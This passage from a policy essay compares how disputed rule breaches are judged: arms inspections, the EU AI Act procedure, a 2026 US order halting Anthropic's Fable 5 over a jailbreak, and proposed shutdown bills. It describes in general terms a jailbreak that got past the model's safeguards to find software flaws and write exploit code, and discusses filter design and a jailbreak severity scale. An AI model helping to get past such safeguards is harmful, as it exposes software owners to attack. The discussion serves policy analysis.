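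The chief inspector, Hans Blix, asked a panel of specialists to assess the missile. *Text of Chief U.N. Inspector's Letter* (Blix, 2003) says that China, France, Germany, Ukraine, Britain and the United States nominated experts, but Russia could not attend. Experts from four countries ran separate computer simulations using data supplied by Iraq. After two days, the panel agreed unanimously that both versions of the missile could exceed 150 km. Their agreement is more convincing because France, Germany and China opposed the American plans for war.

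The panel wanted more data before judging a second missile, the Al Fatah, so the inspectors asked Iraq for clarification instead of ordering the missile's destruction. They also decided to monitor a test stand that could handle more powerful engines. The inspectors thus did not count an inconclusive result or a potential use as a breach.

In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) reported that Iraq had also illegally imported about 380 engines. He ordered Iraq to destroy the Al Samoud 2 missiles, their launching equipment and software, and the engines it had adapted for the missile or otherwise linked to it. Importing the engines was itself a breach, but Iraq had to destroy engines because of their use in a banned missile.

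Iraq began destroying the missiles on March 1, less than three weeks after the panel first met. It had not finished by March 17, according to the *Fifteenth quarterly report* (2003) of UNMOVIC, the UN inspection body. Although the technical question had been settled quickly, the United States and its allies invaded on March 20, mainly over other weapons that inspectors had not found.

The second dispute, over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, lasted more than five years. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. American officials said Russia had flown the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher and less than 500 km from a mobile one. The treaty allowed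 long flights from a fixed launcher for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, so Russia could have used the two sets of tests to disguise a ground-launched missile.

Russia denied this and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 km. In January 2019 it showed journalists and foreign officers a launch canister near Moscow. American officials stayed away because they couldn't tell how far a missile can fly by looking at it. Russia in turn accused the United States of placing launchers in Europe that could fire banned cruise missiles, which Washington denied.

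The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The two governments could raise complaints in a joint commission, which had no neutral members and could decide nothing unless both governments agreed. America's NATO allies endorsed the accusation after seeing intelligence that was not public. The United States suspended the treaty in February 2019 and left it that August.

A neutral panel with access to the 9M729 could have estimated its range from its fuel, engine and weight, much as Blix's experts did for the Al Samoud 2. But Russia would have had to grant access, and it was under much less pressure to do so than Iraq, which had foreign armies on its border. Some American officials also wanted to leave the treaty because China, which had never joined it, was building missiles of the same range. A neutral finding might therefore have clarified who was right without saving the treaty.

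A national regulator can put a company in a position closer to Iraq's than to Russia's, because the company depends on the law for its business. An AI agreement between the United States and China would be more like the INF Treaty. Its drafters would have to agree in advance on who would investigate and what access they would have, because a government accused of a breach has little reason to accept such terms later.

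### The EU procedure

The EU AI Act has a more detailed procedure than the American state laws for deciding whether a model counts as having systemic risk:

1. **Notification.** The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after the provider learns that it will. The two weeks may therefore begin before training ends.
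2. **Rebuttal.** With its notification, the provider may submit arguments that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition.
3. **Decision.** If the Commission finds these arguments insufficiently supported, it rejects them and the model keeps its classification. The Act sets no deadline for this decision.
4. **Alerts and designation.** A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can then designate the model, even if its training took less than 10^25 FLOP. It can also do so without an alert, using criteria such as test results and number of users.
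5. **Reassessment.** The provider of a designated model can ask the Commission to look again, but only after six months and with new, detailed reasons.
6. **Court review.** The provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision within about two months, and can appeal further on points of law. The decision applies in the meantime unless the judges suspend it. If the Commission has imposed a fine, the court can cancel, lower or raise it.

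The invented model M is above the Commission's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so its developer would have to notify the Commission and prove that M doesn't pose systemic risk. A low score on R's 80 cyber tasks would help but wouldn't be enough, because systemic risk also covers other dangers, such as biological weapons. For a model below the threshold, the Commission would have to show that the model poses systemic risk.

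The procedure gives providers a fair hearing, but it could be slow. Models change every few months, so a provider that waits six months for a reassessment and then a year or more for a court may win a ruling about a model it no longer sells. The Commission has faster powers to demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to test it and order the provider to restrict it.

As of late 2026, there appears to be no official record of a rebuttal or of a designation by the Commission. Providers may still have submitted rebuttals. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a model whose provider had won its argument would not be on that list. The Commission could make the procedure more predictable by publishing a summary of each rebuttal and its reasons for accepting or rejecting it.

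### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the American government stopped two models with almost no procedure. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9 with strong safeguards. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for cyber defence. At 5:21 pm on June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. An unnamed source cited by Gold in *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs* said the company had 90 minutes to comply.

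The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes the order on Anthropic's Fable as the first time the administration had made an AI company restrict access to a model. The administration used export controls, which governments designed mainly to keep goods and technology from foreign buyers, but the order also left American hospitals and banks without a tool for finding flaws in their own software.

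The government published no threshold that Fable 5 had crossed. It was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the industry had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is, and that governments therefore had no agreed standard for when to act.

Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. It found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested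 could write the same exploit code.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had seen the research, also found "no unique capabilities" that justified such a reaction. Dozens of researchers and executives signed a letter asking for an open, scientific process. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, disagreed, arguing that a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon usable was plainly serious. The government has not published a test that contradicts Anthropic's.

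Part of the disagreement may come from how Anthropic set its filters. Anthropic designed them to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a wide margin around the dangerous ones. A user who gets past the filters may therefore get answers only to the harmless requests in that margin. Sacks's argument would be strong if the jailbreak had made Mythos 5's full hacking ability available, but by Anthropic's account it fell far short of that.

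Anthropic did not mention a formal appeal in either of its statements. American export law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of government action, although a company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional. Anthropic complied with the order, objected publicly and negotiated. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done under a statute with a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

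The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic also promised to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

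A brief suspension might have been defensible, since officials can't always wait for certainty when a powerful hacking tool may be available to anyone. But within a day or two they could have tried the same requests on weaker models to find out whether withdrawing Fable 5 protected anyone. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law, argued similarly in an essay that Gold quotes, accepting that national security requires discretion but objecting to "the absence of any meaningful process".

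Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it requires and how easily others can find it. A scale like this would have given both sides something specific to argue about in June. But the companies that sell the models are writing it, so a regulator should check where they set the levels before relying on the scale.

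### Who should be able to stop a model

Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 would prevent a repeat of the June order. Only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The judge would apply the bill's high threshold for harm. Evaluators registered with the department would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report any imminent risk that met the threshold. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) stresses that the bill is an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

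Members of the House of Representatives introduced another bill, the FRONTIER Act, in the summer of 2026. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He was comparing the bills as a whole, so his remark doesn't show which would make it easier to stop a model.

California's November recommendations would let state officials order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. They would also require developers to show that they can shut their models down, because a shutdown order could be useless if they can't.

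| | June 2026 order | Anthropic's draft bill | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Federal government | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | State officials |
| Main source of evidence | A rival company's researchers | Registered evaluators, paid by developers | Licensed evaluators, possibly assigned by the state |
| When the model stops | At once | After the judge's order | At once |
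| Independent check | None in public | The judge, before the order | A later review, if legislators provide for one |

In American workplace law, whether an inspector can stop dangerous work without a court order depends on the workplace. If a safety inspector finds an imminent danger in a factory and the employer won't fix it, the Labor Department has to ask a federal court for an order. In a mine, the inspector can order everyone out of the dangerous area at once, and the operator can challenge the order afterwards before an independent commission. Congress gave mine inspectors the stronger power because a delay of hours in a mine can kill many people.

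An AI model that is already attacking computers is like the mine. If an evaluator took the full 72 hours to report under Anthropic's bill, the Commerce Department took two days to prepare its request and the judge took one, the model could stay in use for six days after the assessment. A dangerous ability found before release is like the factory, because the developer can wait for a judge without anyone being harmed.

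Possible political motives are another reason for caution about immediate orders. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models. Without published evidence, the government couldn't easily show that the June order wasn't a punishment, though the earlier label doesn't prove that it was. Involving a judge protects the government's credibility as well as the company.

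The best combination is probably an immediate order that expires after a few days unless a judge extends it. California's legislators could write this into their bill. CalMatters reports that the bill's power would apply when companies refuse to act. That limit is useful because a developer that has already switched off a model doesn't need an order. Congress could similarly change Anthropic's draft to let the Commerce Department act alone for the first week.

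### A checklist for a fair and quick procedure

Applied to rule R and model M, such a procedure might work as follows. The time limits are only suggestions.

1. R names one office as the decider, and the office publishes its standard and test method before it tests anyone.
2. The office chooses a licensed evaluator and pays it from a fee that all large developers share. It has a second team repeat some of the tests.
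3. M's developer hands over M, including a version without refusals, within two days of a request.
4. The office gives the developer its evidence in writing. If some of it is secret, a judge and a lawyer with security clearance can see it on the developer's behalf.
5. The developer has ten working days to reply and may ask for a repeat of any disputed test.
6. In an emergency the office can suspend M before hearing the developer. It suspends only the dangerous function if that is enough, and the suspension ends after seven days unless a judge extends it.
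7. The office finds that M is above the limit, below it or too close to call. If M is too close to call, the office can require more tests and temporary safeguards but can't impose a fine.
8. The office publishes its reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and tells the developer what would get M back on the market.
9. The developer can appeal within 30 days to a panel that took no part in the first decision and includes technical experts. The panel rules within 60 days. A fine waits for the ruling, but a suspension that a judge has extended stays in force.
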